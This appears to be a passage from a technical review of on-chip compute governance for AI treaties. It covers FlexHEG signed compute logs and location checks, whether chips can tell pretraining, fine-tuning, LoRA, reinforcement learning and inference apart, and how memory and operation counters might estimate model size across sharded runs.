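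A hash is also uninformative if nobody has reviewed the program, as will often happen in research. Petrie and Aarne prefer that the developer declare each operation as it happens, including which blocks of memory it reads and writes. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of each result. For the linear layer described earlier, recomputing 500 entries of the output would take about 8 million operations, compared with 5.5 × 10¹¹ for the whole multiplication. If 1% of the entries differed from the declared result, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

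These declarations would restore the relations between kernels, so software could in principle look for gradients flowing back into the weights. Petrie and Aarne list this as future work. They also assume that a chip runs about ten kernels a second, each needing a 1 KB description. That rate looks far too low, since a single inference pass can launch hundreds or thousands of kernels. At 10,000 launches a second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 1 TB of descriptions a second, not the 1 GB they estimate, unless the devices compressed repeated sequences.

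To establish which other chips are taking part, Petrie and Aarne would have the operator declare in advance which devices will communicate. The guarantee processors would then exchange encryption keys only with the devices on that list, so no others could read the traffic.

For location, a server in a known place sends the device a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the device within a distance of

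*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the device is at most 1,500 km away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone has extracted the key and put it in another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

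A hash of the training data identifies the file but doesn't describe it, so an auditor would have to inspect the data, sign its hash and vouch for its contents. O'Gara and colleagues add that in a large training run, only some of the GPUs may handle the input data. The others receive intermediate results, so they would depend on records from the GPUs that handled the data.

No sensor can detect a workload's purpose if permitted and prohibited uses involve the same computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A device could refuse to run certain jobs without a licence, but the authority issuing the licence would have to judge the user's intentions.

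The rule must also come from outside, because a limit such as 10²⁶ operations is a policy choice and doesn't follow from the chip's physics. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept a new rule only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so that no single state could impose one. An operator might still withhold an update it disliked, so devices could require a fresh licence every few months, and each licence would specify the oldest acceptable version of the rule. An expiry date is more reliable than an order to stop, because the operator could block the order before it reached the chip.

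Enforcing an expiry date requires a trustworthy measure of time. If the device counts clock cycles instead of using a real-time clock, an operator could leave the chip idle and save up its permitted use for later.

### Weights without a record

The chain of records is incomplete if somebody trains weights on chips outside the system and then loads them into a device, because the weights arrive without a log. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips will become intractable as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. They cite evidence that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under the assumptions of the serving example, a site just below that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. The paper also cites an attempt to trace the owners of the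 world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which identified the owning company for only 15.7 million of them.

Petrie and Aarne respond by treating everything without a log as suspect. The device would record the amount and hash of all outside data, and the operator would have to get an auditor to confirm where it came from. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, but the device would keep a running total of them.

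The audit would have to be thorough. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB. If an operator hid it in 60 TB of training data, it would make up about one part in 3,750, and an auditor who opened blocks at random would need to inspect about 11,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding any of it. Software could scan all the data for blocks that don't look like text or images, but the operator could try to encode the weights so that they do.

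The other option is a delay, with an auditor or a public blockchain confirming only that the hash had existed for a certain time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if each workload had to halt at 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to be three months old, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by repeatedly restarting from saved weights. The delay would slow a violation but not prevent it, and it would do nothing about a model that somebody finished training elsewhere more than three months ago.

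An operator can also copy weights out of the system to ordinary chips, where further training isn't logged. Petrie and colleagues would restrict such exports, and they suggest setting conservative limits for exportable models. They think it somewhat unlikely that outside work could raise a model's capabilities by more than another tenfold increase in computation would, but this is their judgement and they cite no measurements.

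### Valid signatures on false statements

A valid signature does not protect against a careless auditor, a state that runs a dishonest location server, or a device whose owner has extracted its key. Suppose, in the three-chip example, that B's owner can make it sign anything, and that B deletes A's entry and reports only its own 3 units. If B is the only link to the next chip, A's 4 units disappear from the history. If C also sends its log to that chip, A's entry arrives through C and the total is correct. A model's history is therefore safest when many honest devices hold overlapping copies, as they would during a large run, and most vulnerable when the weights pass through a single device between runs.

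The designers' answer is to avoid relying on any one party. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor, comparing randomly chosen chips with it, and putting processors from different manufacturers in each device so that they can check one another's results. States could keep separate lists of valid device keys and compare them. Petrie and colleagues also expect to need whistleblowers, conventional intelligence and occasional physical inspections, which they accept would require a register of each device's owner and location.

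### State of development in 2026

No one appears to have built a full FlexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne mention one partial prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements and lacks the access to data that their accounting scheme needs. They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their estimates for the main components add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts and fitting them to real data centers. Petrie and colleagues were "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible" but expected early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules.

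In April 2026 Ansari placed FlexHEG's signed claims in the same "requires R&D" category as on-chip metering, and found no published figure for how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of hardware for proving what an AI system computed, lists commitment on the network data path as one of seven open problems. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so committing to data on the network path is close to what an interlock does.

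*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Keyfort, which adds secure timekeeping, software updates and state continuity to an open design for trusted execution environments. State continuity protects a device's saved records from being replaced with older copies. Compute accounting would need this protection, because an operator could otherwise lower the recorded total by restoring last month's log.

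## The case that pretraining, fine-tuning and inference are not distinct at chip level

Compute accounting adds up operations without recording what they were for. Many proposed rules depend on that information because they restrict pretraining but not fine-tuning or inference. Sceptics of on-chip classification doubt that a chip could ever supply it. "Pretraining" and "fine-tuning" describe the history of a set of weights, and "inference" describes what someone is using a model for, so two chips can do the same arithmetic even when their workloads have different names.

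Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, divided a model's life into design, pretraining, enhancement (which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and deployment. They expected these stages to be distinguishable largely by scale. A frontier training run in 2024 would probably use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between them and little Internet traffic. But they were writing about cloud providers, who can count a customer's chips and hours, while a governor on one chip has no such count. Even for cloud providers, they rated classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pretraining and inference, and the rating does not mention fine-tuning.

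### Pretraining and full fine-tuning, step by step

A step of pretraining and a step of full fine-tuning both consist of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. In both cases, chips that train copies of the same model combine their gradients before the update. If the developer keeps the same architecture, batch size, sequence length, number format and optimizer, the chip can run the same kernels in the same order on matrices of the same size, and only the numbers in the matrices differ. Fine-tuning on questions and answers often ignores the loss on the question, but software can do this by setting that part of the loss to zero, which leaves the matrix sizes unchanged.

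Developers save checkpoints during pretraining so that they can resume after a failure. At chip level, resuming from a checkpoint is much like starting fine-tuning, because in both cases the chip loads weights from earlier training and trains them further. A resumed run normally also loads the optimizer's running averages, while fine-tuning often starts them at zero, but the developer can do either in both cases. An operator could therefore pretrain for a week, restart from a checkpoint and call everything after that fine-tuning.

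Several clues might still help a governor. They differ in where it would have to look:

| Clue | Telemetry | Memory inspection | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or trained starting weights | Unlikely to show it | Shows it at the first step, if the governor can find the weights | Needed for the history of trained weights |
| Length of the run | Shows how long this chip has repeated similar steps | May show the optimizer's step counter, which the operator can reset | Needed for work on other chips or before a restart |
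| Batch and sequence length | May give a rough idea from the length of a step | Shows this chip's share in the matrix sizes | Needed for the total batch across all chips |
| Falling loss | Does not show it | Shows it, if the governor can find the loss | Needed to compare it with earlier training |
| Learning rate | Does not show it | Shows it in the optimizer's inputs or the size of the weight changes | Needed for the planned schedule |

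The starting weights are the best clue to whether a chip is pretraining or fine-tuning. Developers usually draw the initial weights at random from a simple distribution, and training gives them a structure that a statistical test could detect. If the initial weights were generated from a seed, as Shavit proposes, a verifier could regenerate them and confirm that training began from scratch. But trained weights don't reveal how much computation produced them, which is why the FlexHEG proposal calls for a signed record. An operator could disguise pretraining as fine-tuning simply by loading weights that were no longer random.

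The loss has the same weakness. An untrained language model spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary, so with *n* possible tokens the loss starts near

*L* ≈ ln *n*

An untrained language model starts with a loss near the natural log of its vocabulary size, which is about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A trained model starts much lower, so the first reading would help distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. But the loss drops quickly at the start of pretraining and then falls slowly, as it may also do in fine-tuning. A governor that missed the start of the run would have little evidence from the loss to tell the two apart.

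Changing the learning rate *η* from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ changes one number in the update but not the kernel, its running time or its memory traffic. Fine-tuning typically uses a lower rate than pretraining's peak rate, but developers usually lower the rate during pretraining, so the ranges overlap. Developers also choose the batch size and sequence length.

How long a chip runs is at best weak evidence of its workload. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pretraining. However, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, describes a reinforcement-learning run that took about five days on 512 H200s. Five days of work recorded on one chip could equally come from a small pretraining run or a short stretch of a large one.

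The sceptics seem to be right about pretraining and full fine-tuning. Telemetry cannot reliably separate the two, and a governor that can read memory could do so only if it observed the start of the run and the operator had not staged a restart.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is easier to distinguish from pretraining, but it also looks more like inference. It leaves the original weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *U* and *V*, so that a linear layer computes

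*Y* = *XW* + *XUV*

For the layer described earlier, *W* has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or 67 million. If the developer chooses a rank of 16, *U* is 8,192 × 16 and *V* is 16 × 8,192. Together they have 262,144 entries, 256 times fewer than *W*. Training changes only these entries.

The backward pass still needs *dX*, because earlier layers have trainable matrices of their own. But it no longer needs the large gradient *dW*. The program computes two small gradients instead:

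*dV* = (*XU*)ᵀ · *dY*

*dU* = *Xᵀ* · (*dY* · *Vᵀ*)

For this layer, LoRA takes two large multiplications instead of the three in full training, plus six small ones that add about 0.6%. LoRA training therefore takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass instead of three times as much, which weakens Rahman and Tajdari's energy argument.

Memory use changes much more. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) gives 16 bytes per weight for full training with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 GB before counting activations. With LoRA, the fixed weights take up 16 GB in 16-bit numbers. If the added weights are 1/256 of the total, as in this layer, there are about 31 million of them, and at 16 bytes each they need only 0.5 GB. Total memory use would therefore be much closer to that of inference, although the chip still has to keep some activations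 for the backward pass.

The update takes less time in proportion to the number of weights updated. By the calculation that gave 23 milliseconds for a full update on an H200, updating 31 million weights takes about 0.09 milliseconds. This helps explain why the classifiers described earlier had difficulty detecting diluted LoRA.

LoRA also undermines a proposal from Heim and colleagues to detect training by watching for changes to the weights in memory. They reasoned that a monitor might be able to observe writes to the region that holds the weights, since weights and activations are typically the only large data structures in memory. They rated this method as not currently possible but difficult to evade. During LoRA training, however, the large region never changes, so the monitor would have to find a much smaller one. Finding *U* and *V* would not show that the chip is training, because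 a server can also run inference with the added matrices kept separate. The developer can also merge them after training by computing *W* ← *W* + *UV*, which gives the finished model the same size and layout as the original.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines text generation and training in a single run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generation stage, called the rollout, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. The paper also counts a stage after each update, when the system sends the new weights to the software that generates answers.

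A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. An answer with score *r* gets the advantage

*Â* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no such signal. Some methods also discard answers after scoring them. Whether a chip's text generation contributed to training can therefore depend on a decision that another machine makes later, so no sensor could register it at the time.

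Generation takes up a large share of these runs. Gholipour and colleagues measured this share in their own tests and collected figures from earlier studies. Yang and colleagues timed eight workloads on systems that alternate between phases. *SortedRL* (2026), which proposes a way to schedule generation, gives a figure for long answers. Some developers also report how they divide their GPUs, as in *Qwen-CUA* and *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which describes another model that operates computers.

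| Source | Measure | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, own tests | Time per step | 49%, or 58% with long reasoning |
| Earlier studies they cite | Time per step | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |
| Yang and colleagues | Time per step | 32% to 71% |
| *SortedRL* | Computing resources, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| *Qwen-CUA* | GPUs | 256 of 512 (50%) |
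| *Mage-VL-Cowork* | GPUs | 8 of 32 (25%) |

The share depends on software as well as on the task. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) reports that in tests with eight GPUs, the best split was two for generation and six for training. After the paper's changes made training more efficient, the best split was five for generation and three for training.

These are mostly shares of time or chips, and the share of operations can be much smaller. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. In Yang and colleagues' system, a fixed reference model then processes the same token, which takes two more, and training on it takes six. Generation accounts for

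2 / (2 + 2 + 6) = 20%

of the operations, ignoring prompts and recomputation. Yet it took 55% of the time in one of their H100 workloads, with 44% for the reference model and training. The tensor cores were active for only 10% of the time during generation, compared with 56% during the other work. Multiplying time by activity gives generation about 18% of the tensor-core work, close to the 20%, although the activity figures may come from a different workload. A governor that counted operations only on chips with a backward pass would miss perhaps a fifth of such a run's arithmetic, but possibly half of its chips or more.

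The arrangement of the chips determines what each governor can record. According to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), synchronous systems run inference and training on the same chips, switching them from an inference program to a training program. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a governor on such a chip might record only inference for that long. Asynchronous systems run inference and training on separate chips. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a large model trained this way.

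A chip that generates training data in such a system receives new weights repeatedly, which may be the best clue to its role. Gholipour and colleagues list other differences from an ordinary service, such as prompts that arrive in large batches and tasks that recur. But large batches are also normal when a company processes documents overnight, and the inference software is often the same. The weight transfers can also be hard to notice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a system that replaces the weights without pausing generation or discarding the key-value cache. Another system in Gholipour and colleagues' survey relies on fewer than 2% of the weights changing in each step, which makes the transfer about seven times faster. A third borrows idle GPUs from a service, so the same chip might process a customer's request and then generate training data for a different model.

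Yang and colleagues' system trains and generates text on every GPU at the same time, using an NVIDIA feature that lets two programs share a chip. The host computer keeps the training state and sends the GPU a few layers at a time. The GPU computes gradients and returns them, and the host's CPU runs the Adam update. A governor looking for the optimizer update on the accelerator would therefore not find it. It would observe weights arriving from the host, as they do when a server loads a model, and the simultaneous generation could hide any pause in training.

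This system was not designed to evade detection. It processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens per second as the better of two existing asynchronous systems, so others have a commercial reason to copy it. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs, and sending every gradient through the host might be less attractive in a run with thousands.

### Generated data and learning in use

Inference can also contribute to training without a live connection to a training run. In distillation, one model generates text and a developer trains another model on it. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a "teacher" above a legal threshold, never releases it and uses its output to train a marketable model below the threshold. The chips running the teacher perform ordinary inference while they generate the data.

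Developers typically discard the text from a reinforcement-learning run once they have used it for an update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats that text as another record of what the model learned, besides the weights. If that record is good enough to train from, an operator could move a file of text instead of a file of weights. A governor on the chip that generated the text could not detect whether anyone kept it.

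A system that learns while in use does both training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari included this among their disguises, along with runs that placed up to 20 batches of inference between training batches. At that upper limit, if all the batches are the same size and a training batch takes three times as many operations as an inference batch, training makes up 3/23, or 13%, of the operations. A company might run the same mixture openly to improve a product from user feedback. The chip's work would then be both training and inference, and a treaty that allowed only one label would have to specify how much training makes a workload count as training.

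### The update step in current practice

Defenders of classification can accept much of this and still hold that large-scale training requires a recognizable change to the weights. Rahman and Tajdari only ask whether a GPU is training, and they count full fine-tuning and LoRA as training, so their approach doesn't depend on telling pretraining from fine-tuning. They also expect training to still include a backward pass, which adds arithmetic.

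Current reinforcement-learning systems support this point. *ReFlow* (2026) describes large-scale generation followed by gradient-based updates as a pattern that modern systems share. *Miles v0.1* (2026) documents production software whose trainer computes a loss and updates the model with Megatron-LM or FSDP, two standard tools for distributed training. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a learning phase that includes a backward pass, while the models that score answers run only a forward pass.

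The defence is stronger for a whole run than for a single chip. Some chips in each of these runs compute gradients, so a verifier monitoring every chip could find them, but a verifier with readings from only one chip might have picked a generator. Even a training chip may rarely update its weights. The *Qwen-CUA* run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes on average, so most 30-second windows would contain no update, although many would contain backward passes. Some learning methods also need no backward pass.

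Other signs of training have become less reliable. Reinforcement learning on computer tasks does not fit the pattern of constant activity and limited outside communication that Heim and colleagues expected. *Mage-VL-Cowork* describes 1,120 simulated desktops on 70 separate host computers that exchange data with the model throughout the run. Heim and colleagues did warn that a workload's signature depends on the model and the training algorithm, so classifiers would need regular updates.

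Ansari points out that existing rules assume dangerous capabilities come mainly from training, but developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation for each answer. Fine-tuning is becoming more powerful too. Ansari concludes that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive framework for governing computation at inference. Even a perfect classifier would not solve this problem, because the difference between training and inference would no longer match the difference in risk.

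### Rules that need no workload category

A limit on total computation can be applied without deciding whether a workload such as reinforcement learning counts as training. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total is an upper bound on any single workload within it. If an operator's chips have performed a total of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, they cannot have contributed more than that to one training run. Because a customer might train part of a model with one provider and continue with another, they recommend also estimating operations per second, which does not require classifying the workload either.

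A general limit on computation can also restrict ordinary services. The ten thousand serving chips in the earlier example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. An allowance large enough for that service would also cover 12 training runs of 10²⁵ operations if the operator stopped serving customers. A lower allowance would rule out the hidden runs but also restrict the service. A general limit therefore works best where legitimate inference needs much less computation than the training that a treaty aims to prevent, which becomes less likely as inference grows.

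A treaty could instead fix the weights that certain chips may run. Each chip would accept only weights, including any LoRA matrices, whose hash was on a signed list, and would have to reload them unchanged. This would prevent training on the chip. It would also obstruct reinforcement learning that used the chip only for generation, since the operator would need approval for each new set of weights, which would have meant 1,000 approvals in the *Qwen-CUA* run. But a model with approved weights could still generate training data for another model.

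Rules can also apply to the finished model. Ansari expects that limits on training computation will need frequent adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do. Such tests apply equally to models produced by pretraining, fine-tuning or distillation. But they require access to the model, so a developer can avoid them by keeping it secret.

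## Whether memory and operation patterns reveal the size of a model

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. A treaty could limit size directly, and the limit would apply to pretraining, fine-tuning and inference. Size also helps in estimating training computation. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A governor could try to estimate size from how much memory the chip uses or from the operations it performs.

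### Dividing memory by bytes per weight

The simplest estimate of a model's size divides the memory in use by the memory each weight needs. Mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 each for the weight and its gradient in 16-bit format, and 4 each for a 32-bit copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. Inference needs only the weight, which takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit.

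Suppose a chip reports 64 GB of memory in use. The largest model that would fit depends on what the chip is doing:

| Work | Bytes per weight | Largest model in 64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, mixed precision | 16 | 4 billion weights |
| Full training, all numbers in 16 bits | 8 | 8 billion |
| LoRA training, with added weights equal to 1/256 of the original | about 2.06 | 31 billion |
| Inference, 16-bit | 2 | 32 billion |
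| Inference, 8-bit | 1 | 64 billion |
| Inference, 4-bit | 0.5 | 128 billion |

The possible model sizes span a 32-fold range, and recognising that the chip is training would only narrow it to eightfold. With Yang and colleagues' system, which sends the GPU only a few layers at a time, memory use doesn't indicate model size at all, because a model of almost any size could pass through 64 GB.

These figures also assume that the weights and their training state fill the memory. In practice they share it with activations, the intermediate results that training has to keep for the backward pass. If a program keeps *k* matrices per layer, each as large as the layer's input, the activations take up roughly

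2 · *k* · *T* · *d* · *n* bytes

where *T* is the number of tokens in the batch, *d* is the width of a layer (how many numbers it holds for each token) and *n* is the number of layers. The 2 is the size of a 16-bit number in bytes.

A model with 36 layers of width 3,072 has about 4 billion weights, so its training state takes 65 GB. With a batch of 16,384 tokens and 16 stored matrices per layer, the activations add 58 GB. If the developer saves memory by keeping only each layer's input and recomputing the rest, the activations add less than 4 GB. The same model could therefore use 69 GB or 123 GB, and a governor that divided total memory by 16 bytes per weight would estimate 4.3 billion or 7.7 billion weights. Doubling the batch would add as much as 58 GB more.

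For inference, the largest addition is usually the key-value cache. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 has about 6.4 billion weights in those layers, which take up 13 GB in 16-bit format. In the simplest design, each layer stores two rows of 4,096 numbers for every token:

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token

A conversation of 4,096 tokens then needs 2.1 GB, and 24 such conversations need 52 GB. Together with the weights, they fill the same 64 GB that a 32-billion-weight model would fill with no conversations. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing stored results between parts of the attention operation, so the governor can't use a fixed amount per token either.

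Serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory in advance, to have room for the cache as requests arrive. The memory reading then reflects the reservation instead of the model. If software reserves all 192 GB on a B200, the GPU with the most memory in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the reading shows only that the chip holds at most 384 billion 4-bit weights. Rahman and Tajdari included reservation among their ways of disguising training, and they added classifier features that describe the resulting flat memory reading. Those features help the classifier recognise training but don't show how much of the reserved space the model occupies.

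A governor with access to individual memory pages could do better, since unused reserved pages have no reads or writes. The page-labelling experiment described earlier, in *Reverse Engineering the Memory Layout of GPU Inference*, suggests that such a governor might even separate weights from the cache.

### Width, depth and bytes read

Operations are a more direct source than memory totals. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes the precise order and layout of a model's mathematical operations as essentially its architecture. The dimensions of the matrices give the width of the layers, and the number of times a similar group of operations repeats gives the depth. Width and depth together determine most of the weight count. In a standard design, a layer has four *d* × *d* matrices for attention and two matrices that widen the data to 4*d* numbers and narrow it again, so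 it has

4*d*² + 2 · (*d* × 4*d*) = 12*d*² weights.

Suppose a governor can read the dimensions and addresses of every matrix multiplication while a chip generates text for one user. It records the same six multiplications 32 times, at different weight addresses each time. Then comes a single multiplication by a much wider matrix, which produces a score for each of 128,000 possible tokens and so marks the end of the pass. The estimate is:

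| Part of the model | Weight matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Feed-forward part, one layer | 2 of 4,096 × 16,384 | 134 million |
| All 32 layers | | 6.44 billion |
| Output scores | 1 of 4,096 × 128,000 | 0.52 billion |
| Total | | 6.97 billion |

The model may also have a table that turns each input token into a row of numbers. Programs look up rows in this table instead of multiplying by it, so it doesn't appear among the multiplications. It could add another 0.52 billion weights, or none if the model also uses its output matrix as this table.

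Memory traffic offers a check on the result. To generate a token, the chip has to read nearly all the weights from its main memory, because they are far too large for its caches. That comes to 13.9 GB in 16-bit format. After 4,096 tokens of conversation, the chip also reads 2.1 GB from the key-value cache, so a trustworthy counter would show about 16.1 GB per pass. The traffic sets an upper limit:

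weights used ≤ bytes read per pass / bytes per weight = 16.1 × 10⁹ / 2 ≈ 8.0 billion

This limit is about 15% above the estimate from the matrix dimensions, and the two are consistent. But the limit depends on the number format. With 4-bit weights, the same traffic would allow 32 billion of them.

Even without a traffic counter, the time between passes limits how many weights a model can use in each one. An H200 can read at most 4.8 TB a second, so a chip that completes a pass every 10 milliseconds can read no more than 48 GB in each. It therefore uses at most 24 billion 16-bit weights or 96 billion 4-bit weights per pass.

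To estimate a model's size, the governor has to divide memory traffic by the number of passes through the weights, not the number of tokens. A server with 32 requests in progress produces 32 tokens per pass, so dividing by tokens would make the model look up to 32 times too small. Training also makes it harder to count layers. With gradient accumulation over eight small batches, a 32-layer model runs 256 forward layers before each update, and recomputing activations adds more. A simple count of repetitions would therefore suggest a much deeper model, although the memory addresses would show that the same weights are being reused. Fused kernels and megakernels would also hide some of the boundaries that the count depends on.

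### Wave and checks on a claimed size

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of this kind to check claims about a model's size on working GPUs. Its system uses Nsight Compute, the NVIDIA profiler described earlier, to collect each kernel's hardware counters, including counts of the operations in matrix multiplications and the bytes they load. It doesn't need to read the matrix dimensions.

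A single multiplication shows why counters can be enough. At the start of each layer's attention step, many models multiply the input by a combined *d* × 3*d* weight matrix. With *m* tokens and 16-bit numbers, the work and the data loaded are

operations = 6*md*²

bytes = 2 · (3*d*² + *md*)

The governor measures both totals and has two unknowns, the number of tokens *m* and the width *d*. For 4 tokens and a width of 1,024, the counters should show about 25.2 million operations and 6.3 MB. When *m* is much smaller than *d*, operations divided by bytes is close to *m*, here 4, and either equation then gives a width of 1,024. Real counts differ somewhat from the theoretical values, for instance when the chip loads the same data twice, so the code compares the two for this multiplication.

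The published code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, describes two kinds of check. One enforces a minimum size and is meant for cloud inference, where a provider could save money by serving a smaller model than the one its customer pays for. The other enforces a maximum, which is closer to what a treaty would need. In both, the software searches for model dimensions that fit the counter readings but break the claimed limit, and it treats finding any as detecting a violation.

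To test the minimum, Xu and colleagues used several configurations of the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen language models, with data from two consumer GPUs (the RTX 4090 and 5080) and the H100. Each run generated two tokens, and the check used the second, which comes from decode. They set the claimed minimum at 0.75 times the model's real size, where the software should find no violation, and at 1.25 times, where it should find one. The tests show whether the method can distinguish a model's size from a limit 25% away. A treaty could probably tolerate an error of that size, because computation thresholds track what models can do only roughly.

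In the tests of the maximum, the operator tries to make the model look smaller by splitting layers into several smaller multiplications. The tests cover 14 cases: one with no splits, three with every layer split, and ten with one to five layers split at random. A governor that read the layer width from a single kernel would get it wrong, but splitting changes the totals very little. Splitting a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix in half leaves the number of operations the same, and with four tokens in the batch, reading the input a second time adds only about 0.1% to the bytes loaded. Adding up whole groups of kernels is therefore a sensible defence against splitting. But the tests used only small layers, with a width of 1,024, and four tokens at a time.

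Rahman and Tajdari report 87 to 93% accuracy for Wave, the monitoring system whose overhead they put at 1,200 to 5,300%. The description of the sept-usc code includes neither figure, although it lists scripts that time inference with and without the full set of counters. The 87 to 93% may not be the share of size claims that Wave classified correctly, because Rahman and Tajdari describe its task as identifying inference workloads and separating families of them, while the code tests limits on size. The reported overhead is plausible for Nsight Compute and might be acceptable for an occasional check of a few tokens.

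None of the published checks involves training. The same arithmetic should apply to a forward pass during training, but the governor would first have to distinguish it from the backward pass, whose multiplications can have the same shapes. A large training batch also makes the width harder to recover from traffic, because activations then make up much more of the data each kernel loads.

Security researchers have also found traces of a model's architecture in coarser signals. *InferNet* (2023) treats aggregate GPU profiles as a source of information about a neural network's architecture, and Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed a network's layout. An article on the blog Computer Architecture Today agrees that such signals have leaked architectures, but adds that no known signal of this kind can recover the weights of models with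 billions of them in a scalable and predictable way. Enforcing a size limit requires only the number of weights, not their values, so this is less of an obstacle for a governor than for someone trying to steal the model.

### Models split across many chips

So far the whole model has been on one chip, but the largest models don't fit on one. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 GB in 16-bit format and 203 GB in 4-bit, more than even a B200 can hold, so its developer has to shard it across chips for inference as well as for training. There are several ways to shard a model, and large training runs usually combine them.

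In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer. The 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix *W* from the earlier example could be cut by columns into eight parts:

*XW* = [*XW*₁, *XW*₂, …, *XW*₈]

Each chip multiplies the same input by its own 8,192 × 1,024 part of the layer's weight matrix, and the chips then exchange results. A governor on one chip would count an eighth of the layer's weights and operations. That chip does the same arithmetic as it would for a complete layer with 1,024 outputs.

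In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips holds the first few layers of the model and passes its output to the group that holds the next few. Counting repetitions therefore gives only the number of layers on the governor's own chip.

In data parallelism, the developer makes several copies of the model, gives each copy a different part of the batch and combines their gradients before the update. Adding copies speeds up the training run but doesn't change how much of the model each chip holds.

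Meta's published configuration for Llama 3 405B shows the combined effect. Meta divided each layer among 8 chips and the layers among 16 pipeline stages, which leaves each chip with

405 billion / (8 × 16) ≈ 3.2 billion weights.

Even a perfect count on the chip would give this number. To get the size of the model, the governor would have to multiply it by the number of shards, and nothing in the chip's own arithmetic fixes that number:

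| How the developer splits the model | Size of a model with 3.2 billion weights per chip |
|---|---|
| No split | 3.2 billion |
| 8 ways by tensor parallelism | 25 billion |
| 8 ways by tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages | 405 billion |
| 8 ways by tensor parallelism, 64 pipeline stages | 1.6 trillion |

The number of copies doesn't appear in this calculation. Meta used the same 8-by-16 split on 8,192 GPUs, with 64 copies, and on 16,384 GPUs, with 128 copies, so the shard on each chip was the same in both cases.

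Data parallelism does affect the memory estimate, because the copies of the model can divide the optimizer's state among themselves. A chip that stored all 16 bytes for each of its 3.2 billion weights would need 51 GB. If it instead stored the 16-bit weights and gradients, at 4 bytes per weight, and the 128 copies divided the 12 bytes of optimizer state, it would need about 4.1 bytes per weight, or 13 GB. A governor that assumed 16 bytes per weight would then estimate 0.8 billion weights, only a quarter of the number in the chip's own shard of the model.

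The shape of a shard can suggest that it belongs to a larger model. A complete model with 3.2 billion weights would typically have around 28 layers, each about 3,000 numbers wide. A chip in the Llama 3 run held an eighth of about eight layers, each 16,384 wide. Tensor parallelism by columns leaves one side of the matrix at full width, so the feed-forward part of a layer would appear as a 16,384 × 6,656 matrix. This matrix narrows the data, whereas a standard layer would widen it, so a governor that could read the dimensions would have good evidence that the chip held a shard. It might even be able to infer the eightfold split from the usual proportions of a layer.

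That would raise the chip's estimate from 3.2 billion weights to about 25 billion, which still covers only eight layers. The estimate would remain too low by a factor of 16 because the pipeline puts the other layers on other chips. A chip in the middle of a pipeline neither looks up input tokens nor computes output scores, which suggests that other chips hold layers before and after its own but doesn't show how many. Traffic between the shards is another clue, though it comes from outside the chip's arithmetic. These inferences also depend on the operator using ordinary proportions and an ordinary split, and an operator with something to hide could choose others with some loss of speed.

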